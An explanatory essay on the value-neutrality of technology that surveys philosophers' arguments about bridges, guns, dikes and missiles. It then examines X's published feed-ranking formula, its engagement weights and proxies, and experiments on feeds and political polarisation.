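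Miller thinks the dispute also affects what engineers may build. He imagines that most people have turned into zombies and that the survivors are considering building gas chambers to kill them. If gas chambers are inherently evil, nobody should build them even then. If they are neutral, he argues, they must have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh the two. In *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette (2000) made a related objection to an earlier book by Pitt. She says that something designed for indiscriminate killing, which nobody can use in any other way, cannot be neutral.

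A defender of the neutrality thesis doesn't have to accept this. The thesis places moral value in uses, and an object may have no good use. If a weapon could only kill indiscriminately, its designers would have no good use to weigh against the bad, so on either view they would have an overwhelming reason not to build it. The zombie case is different because the survivors have a use for the chambers that they consider good. Whether they may build them depends on whether that use is acceptable, which people on both sides can debate.

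### Bricks, stones and bridges

Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong, but thinks much of Miller's case would not persuade a determined opponent. Miller says a danger sign embodies safety, partly because its shape and reflective surface help drivers see it. Pitt's defender can reply that the message is about safety, but the metal would be the same whatever people painted on it.

Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, when he describes a bridge as bricks, stones and pavement. Heyndels adopts the dual-nature view of Kroes and Meijers, on which that description leaves out what people made the bridge to do. He concludes that nobody can describe an artefact as an artefact without the concepts of function and intention.

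He then argues that researchers discover functions and intentions all the time. In the dispute about Moses, for example, Joerges and Winner both treat what Moses wanted as a question that evidence can help answer. The evidence may be poor, but that is a common problem in history. Sociologists can even discover functions that nobody intended, as when a totem pole strengthens the identity of a tribe whose members have never thought of it that way.

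Heyndels connects functions to values through intentions, because people can approve or disapprove of an intention. On his account, an artefact embodies a moral value if its original purpose was morally good or bad and most of its later uses deserve the same verdict. The death camps meet this condition, as do the sea dikes that van de Poel and Kroes use as their example of an artefact with a good value. The value can change if most later uses deserve the opposite verdict.

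Heyndels also allows that an artefact can have bad effects without bad intentions. In 2009, users of an HP camera found that it followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He would say that such a camera goes against the value of fairness even if its designers meant no harm.

Heyndels also objects to Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement, because fairness is something people can endorse, not an endorsement itself. If values had to be endorsements, only something with a mind could have them, and Pitt's claim that artefacts carry no values would be true by definition after all. This is a serious objection, and Miller raises a similar one. Costa and Andrade add that the definition is circular, because preferring one state of affairs to another already means valuing it.

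Pitt could give up the definition and still rely on the example of the two bridges built from one blueprint. Heyndels would presumably answer that the bridges are alike as structures but different as artefacts, because only one has the function of keeping poor passengers away. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote may be physically just like a real one and still not be genuine. Pitt could reply that the prejudice is then in the bridge's history, not in the bridge. The two sides would then agree about who built the bridge, why, and which vehicles it stops, but disagree about whether a fact about where a thing came from is a fact about the thing.

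### The exchange with Morrow

Pitt defended neutrality again in 2023, in an exchange with the philosopher David Morrow that Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) summarise in *The Ethics of Technology*. Morrow argues that technologies change which actions are easy or difficult, and so can lead to bad results that their users never intended. Pitt answers that nobody can detect a value in a technology, and that responsibility lies with the users, societies and institutions that choose and regulate it.

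Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi prefer Pitt's case. They think Morrow shows how designs influence behaviour but not that technologies have values of their own. The criticism is fair, but Morrow and Pitt are not discussing quite the same thesis. Morrow defines neutrality as the claim that good or bad outcomes depend on users' decisions and intentions. His argument works against that claim but not against Pitt's, because a device could regularly defeat good intentions without containing any value.

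They also worry that Morrow's emphasis on designers lets users and institutions escape blame. But people can misuse the neutrality view too. Miller cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. Heyndels rejects neutrality but still holds that only human beings are responsible.

In his 2023 contribution, Pitt discusses face-recognition programs that work less well on black people, and attributes the bias to the programmers. Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers need not have been biased. If they weren't, Pitt can't attribute the program's unequal treatment of people to anyone's prejudice. He could call this treatment a harmful defect and deny that it is a value. Costa and Andrade would have little objection, because they think we can judge an artefact's purpose and how it works as right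 or wrong without saying that it contains a value.

### The weakest premise

Pitt's argument depends on what counts as identifying a value "from" an artefact. If we may only examine and measure the object, Pitt is right that we won't find a value. But measurements alone don't tell us that a corkscrew is for opening bottles either, and nobody concludes that corkscrews have no function. On this reading, he has no good reason to insist that values be identifiable in this way.

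It is much more reasonable to require that a value show up in the evidence if we may also read the designers' letters, interview the people who ordered the object and watch what happens when others use it. But Pitt can then no longer assume that we would find nothing, because investigators use such evidence to learn why a council put bars on its benches. As Heyndels says, the claim that nobody can identify values is therefore the weakest part of the argument once we interpret the requirement plausibly.

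Heyndels's own argument has the same gap. A council's records may show that it installed the bars to stop people sleeping on the benches, but they can't show that this was wrong. A councillor might say that she wanted to keep the seats free for people waiting for a bus. We need a moral argument as well as the records to decide whether the council was wrong, and a defender of Pitt can say that neither the councillor's aim nor our judgement of it is in the bench.

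The problem with this defence is that it applies equally to actions. If a man pushes a stranger off a bench, a film of the push will show how fast his arm moved, but not whether he was being cruel or saving her from a falling branch. We have to find out what he intended before we can judge the push. Defenders of neutrality readily call actions good or bad, even though cruelty has no colour or weight. They need another reason to treat the bench differently, perhaps that a push is something a person does, whereas the bars on the bench will keep people from lying down even after everyone who voted for them has died.

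## How a design could carry a value

A rock with a sharp ridge may be just as hard to sleep on as a bench with bars, but nobody calls the rock hostile to homeless people. Anyone who thinks the bench carries a moral value has to explain how it differs from the rock. The obvious difference is that somebody designed the bench to keep people from lying down. Some philosophers look instead at how an object affects the people around it, and by that standard the rock and the bench may be more alike than they seem.

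### Designing a dike for safety

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes explain how a design could carry a value in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). They begin with two distinctions. Something has *final* value if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is good as a means to something else. Its value is *intrinsic* if it depends only on the thing itself, and *extrinsic* if it depends on the thing's relation to something else. Final value can be extrinsic. For example, a daughter may treasure her mother's wedding ring for its own sake, but only because it was her mother's.

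Van de Poel and Kroes think that if artefacts embody moral values, the values must be of this mixed kind. Nobody disputes that artefacts have instrumental value, but the two philosophers question whether it is a real value at all, because the fact that a knife cuts well gives nobody a reason to use it unless there is a good reason to cut something. They rule out intrinsic value because what people meant an object to do is what makes it an artefact, and that is a relation to something outside the object.

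Even then, many extrinsic final values have nothing to do with design. The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may be valuable as a historical object, but it owes that value to one day in 1793. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore consider only the features that people designed into an artefact, and arrive at this condition:

An artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and, as a result, its designed features can help achieve that value in appropriate circumstances.

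They treat this as enough for a value to be embodied, but leave open whether there are other ways. Their condition is looser than Miller's principle, which also requires that the features have no other reasonable justification.

Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to keep the sea off the land, and engineers design it to meet legal norms for the safety of the people who live there, so its function is hard to separate from the value of safety. A kitchen knife may contribute to somebody's health by chopping vegetables, but we can describe its function completely without mentioning health. A speed bump is like the dike, because slowing cars in a residential street is closely tied to traffic safety. A hygrometer, which measures moisture in the air, is like the knife. A museum can use one to protect its paintings, but that isn't the hygrometer's function.

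The chapter concedes that a special "museum hygrometer" might have that function, but a tool's function can be described in more than one way. A surgeon's scalpel cuts just as a kitchen knife does, and we could say that its function is to cut flesh or to help patients recover. Whether it embodies the value of health seems to depend on which description we choose. The dike looks like a clear case partly because people use dikes for only one purpose.

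The condition requires both an intention and a capacity. People may admire a pacemaker because it saves lives, but one that was more likely to kill its wearer would not deserve admiration, however good its designers' intentions. Car exhaust has the capacity to pollute but doesn't meet the condition, since nobody designs cars in order to pollute. Designing for safety need only mean trying to give the object the capacity to keep people safe, so a designer's private motives matter less than the word "intention" suggests. An engineer who cares only about his fee but carefully follows the safety norms when designing a dike has still designed it for safety.

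Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish between the *intended* value that designers hope to build in, the *embodied* value that the design has the potential to achieve, and the *realised* value that people actually get. Speed bumps installed on a racing track to make a race more exciting still embody traffic safety but do not realise it. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest identifying the embodied value by asking what would happen if people used the artefact properly. They also hold designers responsible for anticipating what users will do, because designers could otherwise abuse this test by inventing a "proper use" that no real person would follow.

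### What an object makes easy

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, discusses two of the philosopher Michael Klenk's objections to this account. The first is that designers' intentions lie in the past, so an artefact's value can never change, only disappear when the artefact stops working. Suppose villagers build a watchtower to look out for forest fires, and a later government uses it to guard a prison camp. On this account, the tower would still embody safety, and nothing else, for as long as a guard could see a fire from it. We could answer that the government had redesigned the tower if it had added searchlights, but not if it had only replaced the people inside.

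Klenk's second objection is that we often can't tell what designers intended, because many intentions could lead to the same design. Tollon gives the example of an engineer who copies another's product exactly but for a different purpose. The two products would then embody different values, like the two bridges built from one blueprint. Tollon treats this as a serious problem for judging the products. It is less serious than the first objection, because the designers may have had a definite intention even if we can't find out what it was.

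Klenk proposes to judge artefacts by their *affordances*, the actions that an object makes possible or easy for a particular user. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea to describe how animals perceive their surroundings. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult human and shelter to a small animal. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. The makers need not have intended that ability, and nobody need ever use it. A rifle in a locked cabinet still makes killing easy, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light.

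This account deals well with the watchtower, which has given guards a new ability in new conditions. It runs into trouble because objects make so many actions possible. A frying pan can kill somebody, but few people would call frying pans morally bad. Klenk responds by asking how easily a normal user would succeed in normal circumstances. That separates the pan from the rifle, but what counts as normal depends on the setting. A pistol may be normal on a remote farm and alarming in a school. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* takes the point further with a gun floating in outer space, which Miller considers value-neutral because it affects nobody. If aliens found it and it couldn't harm them, it would not have the value for them that it arguably has for us.

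Tollon adds that affordances differ in how *meaningful* they are to a person. A forest path is just a way out of the trees for one walker, but the way home for another. Affordances also differ in *force*, or how strongly they invite an action. An AK-47 and a handgun both make killing possible, but Tollon thinks the AK-47 invites it more strongly because its designers made it as lethal as they could, whereas a small handgun might be meant only for self-defence. This explanation brings designers' intentions back into an account that was supposed to work without them. The rifle's range and rate of fire would be better evidence of its force.

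A design can influence what people do without enabling them to do anything new. When Britain began enrolling workers in pension schemes unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 per cent, according to Tollon. Workers could join or stay out under either system, but the new one relied on people's tendency to leave things as they are.

People can agree about what an object makes easy and still disagree about whether that is good. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *On Guns and other Devices*, recalls that Americans on the frontier called guns "equalizers" because a weak person could beat a strong one. In feudal Japan, the upper class learned swordsmanship from childhood, and their rule rested on that skill. The Tokugawa government later took control of guns and gunmakers, and Feenberg suggests that it feared what would happen if an untrained commoner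 could easily kill a samurai. A samurai and a rebellious peasant could have agreed completely about what the gun made easy, but deciding which of them should have welcomed it requires a moral argument about aristocracy as well as facts about guns.

A tool's price also affects who gets the ability it provides. Feenberg says a good rifle cost about $40 during the American Civil War, many months' pay for an unskilled worker, while a far more powerful AK-47 now costs $30 in some African war zones.

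### Cheaper actions and unchanged motives

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, bases his whole argument on costs, which include time, effort and embarrassment as well as money. An invention lowers the cost of some actions relative to others, so people may act differently even though what they want hasn't changed.

He imagines a theatre lover called Iris who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a show at the nearby community theatre is worth 6, and each hour of travel takes away 1. Broadway is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4 points after the round trip, so she sees the local show. When a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and she goes there instead. The train has changed her choice without changing her tastes or forcing her to do anything.

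Morrow uses this model against one version of neutrality, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users don't know what they are doing or have "vicious" preferences, ones that deserve condemnation in themselves. Morrow gives two kinds of counterexample, in which ordinary people who know what they are doing use an invention and make matters worse.

Overfishing is an example of the first kind. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and their old nets can't catch enough fish to damage it. A powerful new net brings a boat an extra catch worth 5 this year but reduces later catches by 8 in total, and the ten boats share that loss equally. A skipper who uses the new net gains 5 and loses 0.8, so she is better off using it whatever the others do. If all ten skippers use it, each gains 5 and loses 8, so they would all have been better off if nobody had invented the net.

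The second kind depends on impatience. An evening of television is enjoyable at once, while learning an instrument is dull at first and rewarding later. Someone who gives too little weight to the future may give up the piano when television arrives and regret it ten years later.

A defender of neutrality could reply that selfishness and impatience are vices, so the users are still at fault. Morrow answers that morality doesn't require a skipper to give up income when doing so would save almost no fish. He adds that even if these are failings, nearly everybody has them. Blaming those failings for the damage is like saying that the trouble with a toxic insecticide is that humans are susceptible to poison. This is a good answer for anyone deciding what to build, since engineers design things for people as they are.

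Morrow's test has the strange consequence that a fishing net could fail to be neutral while a gas chamber passed. He accepts that even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, because their effects depended on people with vicious preferences. The test is useful for identifying inventions that lead decent people into harm, but it doesn't show whether an object is evil. The net is also harmless where the law limits catches and inspectors enforce the limits, so the harm comes from the combination of the net and the lack of rules.

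His example of a website about political candidates is more clearly about design. If the site is slow and difficult to use, well-funded interest groups will learn from it, but most voters won't bother to use it. An easier layout would help ordinary voters too. The information and the potential users are the same in both cases, so the difference in who benefits comes from the layout alone.

Costs can also keep a technology from realising the value it embodies. Van de Poel and Kroes would say that a light bulb designed to save energy embodies sustainability. But if it uses a fifth of the electricity and people respond by keeping lights on for six times as many hours, total consumption rises by a fifth. Morrow notes that his model could predict whether this would happen, given the right figures for supply and demand.

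### The rifle that felt like a broomstick

According to the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's *mediation* theory, an artefact helps to shape both its user and the situation, as well as changing the user's options. If one of two men in a quarrel is holding a gun, he becomes a potential gunman and the other man a potential victim, which changes the quarrel. Tools can also affect perception. A thermal camera shows the heat escaping from a house but not the colour of its front door.

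Miller doubts that a description of experience can establish this for everyone. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of compulsory, non-combat military service, and says he felt no more like a potential gunman than if he had been carrying "a heavy broomstick". By contrast, Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was "like becoming a superhero", and he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how someone who has only seen guns in films could judge. He means this as a friendly warning that the argument may persuade only people who already agree with it.

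Verbeek could reply that the two men were in very different situations. A soldier whose job never involves shooting is surrounded by people with the same rifle, while a teenager with a hidden pistol suddenly has an advantage over boys he used to fear. Some of a gun's effects also don't depend on how its owner feels. A stranger could not safely have treated Miller's rifle as a broomstick if it was pointing at him. But the more we explain a gun's effect by its owner's street, job and history, the less reason we have to say that the value is in the gun.

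Verbeek also makes the much bolder claim that moral agency belongs partly to humans and partly to artefacts. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reject it. They examine three claims that he makes in its support:

- Artefacts actively shape how people perceive the world and act in it.
- Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
- Technologies have intentionality, as when a fountain pen makes a writer slow down and think.

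Peterson and Spahn reply that artefacts influence people but are not active, since the designers and sellers are the ones who act. Humans and technologies exist separately, because a solar-powered satellite could keep orbiting for decades after the last human died. The pen is like a path through an Alpine valley, which encourages people to go one way rather than another, though nobody thinks the path intends anything. Verbeek says ultrasound scans present a foetus as a possible patient. Peterson and Spahn reply that a scan may change what parents believe about the foetus, but it doesn't change what the foetus is.

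These replies count against the claim that artefacts have agency in the usual sense, which requires being able to intend something and answer for it. They don't count against the weaker claim that artefacts deserve moral attention. A FutureLearn course on the philosophy of technology, which takes Verbeek's side, says that nobody is proposing to blame cars for accidents. It argues that noticing what things do increases human responsibility, because people see more things that they could design well or badly.

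Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers take a position in between. They hold that artefacts are morally relevant because they change a person's *action scheme*, which is the set of actions available in a situation and how attractive each one is. A mobile phone, for example, adds to what its owner can do. They don't hold the artefact responsible for what follows. Peterson and Spahn object that this would make flowers and volcanoes morally relevant too, because they also affect people's options.

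They prefer a *weak neutrality thesis*, on which an artefact can affect how we should judge an action but is never an agent or responsible, and has at most instrumental value. In their example, which Tollon quotes, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, they die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The terrorist is equally wicked in both cases, but the bomb makes an enormous difference to what he has done.

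Nobody decides how a volcano will affect people's options, but a designer can often choose between a layout that helps most voters and one that helps a few. The comparison with volcanoes leaves out this important difference, which is a reason to examine designs more closely than volcanoes. Peterson and Spahn could accept that reason and still insist that the value is only in the designer's choice, so the difference does not settle whether the design itself carries a value.

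### Unequal pulls towards good and bad

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* that every technology is "double-charged", meaning that its design encourages both good and bad uses, but not equally. A Swiss Army knife and a bayonet can both cut bread or wound someone, but the knife is much better suited to harmless jobs. Floridi therefore rejects the version of neutrality in which an artefact's values always cancel out.

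It fits many everyday judgements better than a simple division into good, bad and neutral objects, but the two pulls are hard to compare. Cooks use kitchen knives millions of times for every stabbing, whereas a handgun may lie in a drawer for years and then be used to kill someone. Counting uses could give a different answer from weighing consequences, particularly for objects that people keep mainly to frighten others away.

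Floridi groups digital technology, including AI, with the Swiss Army knife, as a force for good "when properly designed". The qualification makes the claim hard to refute, because any harmful system can be called badly designed. He also says that people who choose the values in a design often prefer to hide their choices, and that they will be found defending the neutrality of technology. That may be true of some of them, but their self-interest wouldn't make the view wrong.

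### A knife, a handgun, a dike and a missile

The table applies these accounts to four artefacts. Most entries are inferred from the condition each account sets, not taken from verdicts its supporters have published.

| Account | Kitchen knife | Handgun | Sea dike | Homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for a value | None: its function is to cut | Depends on whether its makers designed it for protection or for something else | Safety | Depends on what its makers wanted to achieve by destroying aircraft |
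| Affordance | Good: makes cooking easy in most homes | Makes killing easy for almost anyone, including someone defending herself | Good: lets people live safely on low land | Lets a trained crew destroy an aircraft from far away |
| Cost of actions | Neutral if only cruel or careless users do harm with it | Not neutral if frightened neighbours all buy one and end up less safe | Not neutral if it tempts too many people to build on land that may still flood | Not neutral if rival states arm themselves and all end up in more danger |
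| Mediation | Changes little in a kitchen and much more in a fight | Turns its holder into a potential gunman | Makes low land seem a natural place for a town | Lets a crew deal with a source of heat without seeing the pilot |
| Double charge | Mostly towards good uses | Towards both, with a strong pull towards harm | Almost entirely towards good | Mostly towards destruction, though it can protect a city |

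The dike gets the most favourable entries, but even here a good intention and a bad effect can occur together. Suppose a dike stops every ordinary flood for eighty years, so thousands of people move in behind it, and then an exceptional storm breaks through. More people may drown than if nobody had built the dike. The dike embodied safety all along by van de Poel and Kroes's condition, because its designers gave it the capacity to keep people safe and it usually did. On Morrow's account, it also made it easier for people who had done nothing wrong to choose a dangerous place to live.

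A row of natural sand dunes might protect the same town just as well. Nobody designed the dunes, so they do not embody safety in van de Poel and Kroes's sense. But they give people the same ability to live there, and an affordance account has no obvious reason to treat them differently. The same applies to the bench and the rock. Supporters of affordances can accept this, since Gibson's idea was not limited to artefacts, but they then give up the claim that the bench is wrong in a way the rock is not.

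Handguns can have the same effects even when their makers have different intentions. Suppose two factories make identical pistols, one for shopkeepers who want protection and the other for a gang. If we judge by the designers' aims, the pistols embody different values, even though they have the same affordances once they reach the same street. A city council deciding whether to allow pistols should care mainly about what they make easy there, while a court judging the factory owners needs to know what the owners were trying to do.

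The missile's destructive power doesn't settle whether it is morally bad. Van de Poel and Kroes mention the philosopher Maarten Franssen's suggestion that an artefact is morally bad if its requirements explicitly state a morally bad outcome as the goal. "Destroy airliners full of passengers" would be such a requirement, but "hit an aircraft" is not clearly one, because shooting down a bomber on its way to a city might save thousands of people. Yet a missile designed to meet the second requirement could be just as good at destroying airliners.

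### Values without goals and goals without values

A sea dike does not behave as if it had a goal. It cannot detect rising water or respond to it, and if a storm opens a gap, the gap stays open until somebody repairs it. If van de Poel and Kroes are right, the dike still carries the value of safety, because people designed it to protect the town behind it and it can do so.

Engineers could replace part of the dike with a barrier that measures the height of the sea and closes its gates when the water gets too high. The barrier would correct for a disturbance, as a thermostat does, so its behaviour would be goal-directed in a way that the dike's is not. But it would carry the same moral value as the dike, for the same reason. The feedback might make people safer without adding another moral value.

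The missile's goal is likewise not a moral value, because the direction of a heat source is neither good nor bad. A rescue team could fit the same sensor and steering rule to a small drone that finds lost climbers by their body heat and drops blankets beside them. The drone would home on heat and correct its course in the same way as a missile carrying explosives to a pilot.

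## Recommender systems: what a ranking formula aims at

A *recommender system* chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. The missile and the rescue drone each follow a single signal, but the recommender system on the social network X predicts about sixty things that a user might do, and the company decides how much each prediction counts. Critics often say that these systems exist to keep people scrolling, while companies tend to say that they show people what they like. X has published its ranking formula, so outsiders can check both descriptions against it.

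### How X builds a feed

In August 2026, X released the code for its main feed together with the numbers it uses to rank posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the code with the help of AI, describe what happens when someone opens the app:

1. The software gathers a few thousand candidates. One part supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, called Phoenix, searches for posts by strangers that might suit her.
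2. It removes duplicates, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.
3. Phoenix predicts how likely she is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link or reporting it.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results.
5. It adjusts the totals. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, for example, and a post by a stranger keeps 75 per cent.
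6. It sorts the posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The spare 15 replace any that fail a last check on whether X allows the user to see them.

The fourth step is the ranking formula:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In August, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Unwelcome reactions had negative weights, including −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

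These weights multiply the chance that a particular user will react to a post, so a rare reaction needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. According to X's developers, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.004 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.009. Many people misread the weights as points that a post earns or loses with each reaction. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, described replies as worth about 5 points per action, and others calculated that one report would cancel 468 likes. X's developers corrected this misreading the day after the release.

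### Two posts change places

In this invented example, a user follows a newspaper columnist and a gardening magazine, and neither follows her back. The columnist has posted an attack on cyclists, and the magazine a photograph of a pear tree. Phoenix predicts that she is more likely to like the photograph but more likely to argue with the columnist. The table uses the August weights and leaves out every other reaction.

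| Reaction | Weight | Columnist: chance and contribution | Pear tree: chance and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4%, adds 0.020 | 12%, adds 0.060 |
| Reply | 5 | 3%, adds 0.150 | 0.6%, adds 0.030 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2%, subtracts 0.086 | 0.05%, subtracts 0.022 |
| Score | | 0.084 | 0.068 |

The columnist comes first, even though the user is three times as likely to like the pear tree and four times as likely to say she isn't interested in the columnist.

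X has since increased the penalty for "not interested" in several steps. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, puts it at −55.72 after a release in late November or early December 2026, in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. If we change only that weight and keep the same user, posts and predictions, the columnist's score falls to 0.059 and the pear tree's to 0.062, so the pear tree moves to the top. X had also raised the weight of a like to 0.708 by then, which would widen the pear tree's lead, with 0.087 to the columnist's 0.067.

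The weights had already changed a great deal since X, then called Twitter, first published them in 2023. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. A reply originally had a weight of 27, or 75 if the post's author answered it, according to Messing's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Twitter soon cut the weight of an ordinary reply to 13.5, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported. A like had a weight of 0.5 throughout, so a reply went from counting 54 times as much as a like to 27 times, and by August 2026 to 10 times.

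These ratios are only a rough measure of how much the company cared about replies in each period, because the weights also compensate for how rare a reaction is and the model behind the predictions has changed. But they show how easily a company can alter what its feed favours. Narayanan points out that Twitter kept the 2023 formula in a separate file from the main code because staff adjusted it so often.

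### Where the goal lies

An *objective function* is the quantity that a system is built or trained to make as large or as small as possible. For the ranking step, that quantity is the weighted sum. Someone looking for the feed's goal can easily read the weights, but they contain nothing about cyclists or pear trees. A weight of 5 for replies puts the columnist first only if Phoenix predicts that he will get them.

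Phoenix is a neural network, so nobody can read its preferences from a list of weights for likes and replies. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argues that this has changed where a political slant might be found. The institute says earlier code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. In the newer system, any such preference would be inside the trained model, which has learned what tends to attract attention. The institute thinks this benefits populist and right-wing accounts, because insults and outrage get quick reactions.

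If it is right, the slant doesn't have to be anyone's aim. Training pushes a predictor to be accurate, so a model that predicts too many replies is as faulty as one that predicts too few. It will learn to predict replies to insults only if people do reply to them. Narayanan similarly argues that the data a recommender system learns from usually affects its behavior more than the learning method does. If the public argued mainly about fruit trees, the same weights would fill X's feed with posts about fruit trees.

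The company has aims that appear nowhere in the formula. As Messing describes the usual commercial reasoning, engaging posts keep people logged in, and people who stay longer see more advertisements. A reply is useful to the company largely because it is a sign that someone will stay or come back.

We can separate these candidates with the kind of test Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which we change the effects of an action and see what adapts. If users lost interest in cyclists and began to argue about trains, Phoenix would learn this from new data, and posts about trains would rank higher without anybody editing a weight. But if arguing began to drive people off the site, the formula would still add 5 times the chance of a reply to every score until somebody at X noticed the drop in users and changed the weight.

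So the software, together with its regular training, is goal-directed towards the reactions in the formula, while the aim of keeping people on the site belongs to the company. Users' habits determine which posts serve the software's goal, much as an aircraft's position determines which way a missile turns, but they aren't a goal in either sense. The feed's purpose is still derived in Jonas's sense, since X chose the reactions and can replace them.

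The comparison with a missile is also limited, because the software makes no corrections while it sorts a single batch of posts, and a list of weights is no more goal-directed than a recipe. The feedback comes afterwards, when the user's reactions become part of the history Phoenix uses to make its next predictions.

### Satisfaction and its substitutes

Companies rarely say they are trying to produce replies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* that it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting. To find such content, the system predicts, among other things, how long someone will look at a post. Because software can't measure enjoyment directly, designers use viewing time as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about.

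A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the thing it replaces. Viewing time often does, since people tend to linger over what they like, but they also linger over a car crash. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula apparently ignored whether someone would pause over a post while scrolling, because he thought rewarding such pauses would spread trashy material that people can't help staring at. By August 2026, X's formula included viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October Musk announced models that would better predict viewing time and identify posts that people read to the end. Finishing a post is probably a better sign of interest than viewing time alone, because a badly written post can also take a long time to read.

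A proxy becomes less reliable when people know about it and have a reason to push it up. Once people learn that replies raise a post's score, some of them will write posts just to get replies. X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to a description in the code, quoted by Mick, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If the columnist's attack on cyclists received the reply label, its August score would drop from 0.084 to −0.066. The engineers would then be correcting the proxy by hand, because counting replies can't separate an honest argument from a baited one.

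### What users say they want

Researchers can measure the gap between engagement and satisfaction by asking users about the same posts that the software ranks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

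The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary. Over all tweets, people liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the newest tweets, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they liked it less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's selection also contained more anger (0.47 SD), more partisan tweets (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD), and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD).

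Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so the formula was doing what the company built it to do. For political tweets, this was not what users said they wanted. But the small positive result for all tweets is just as important, because it counts against the idea that engagement ranking simply serves people what they dislike.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each person had rated highest. Its tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, and were less partisan. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a feed that followed them could show people fewer posts from their opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person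 to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

A feed can contain more anger without making its readers permanently angrier. The largest experiments on this question took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Guess and colleagues gave some users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. Milli and colleagues report that surveys between two weeks and three months later showed no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. A related experiment on Facebook reduced how much people saw from sources on their own political side, which didn't detectably change their attitudes either.

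These null results are strong evidence against the claim that switching off the ranking would quickly make individual users more tolerant. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform switched it off for everybody. Politicians and newspapers write with the ranked feed in mind, and they would have kept doing so while a few thousand people saw their posts in a different order. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta results, but it is only an argument that a larger effect is possible and doesn't provide evidence that one exists.

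*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only part of the ranking on X. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A browser extension then moved these posts up or down in people's feeds. The 1,256 Americans who completed the experiment, in the summer of 2024, used X normally for three days and then with reordered feeds for seven.

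Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of rising party hostility in the United States. That comparison makes a small effect sound large. The effect is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People reported less anger and sadness while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

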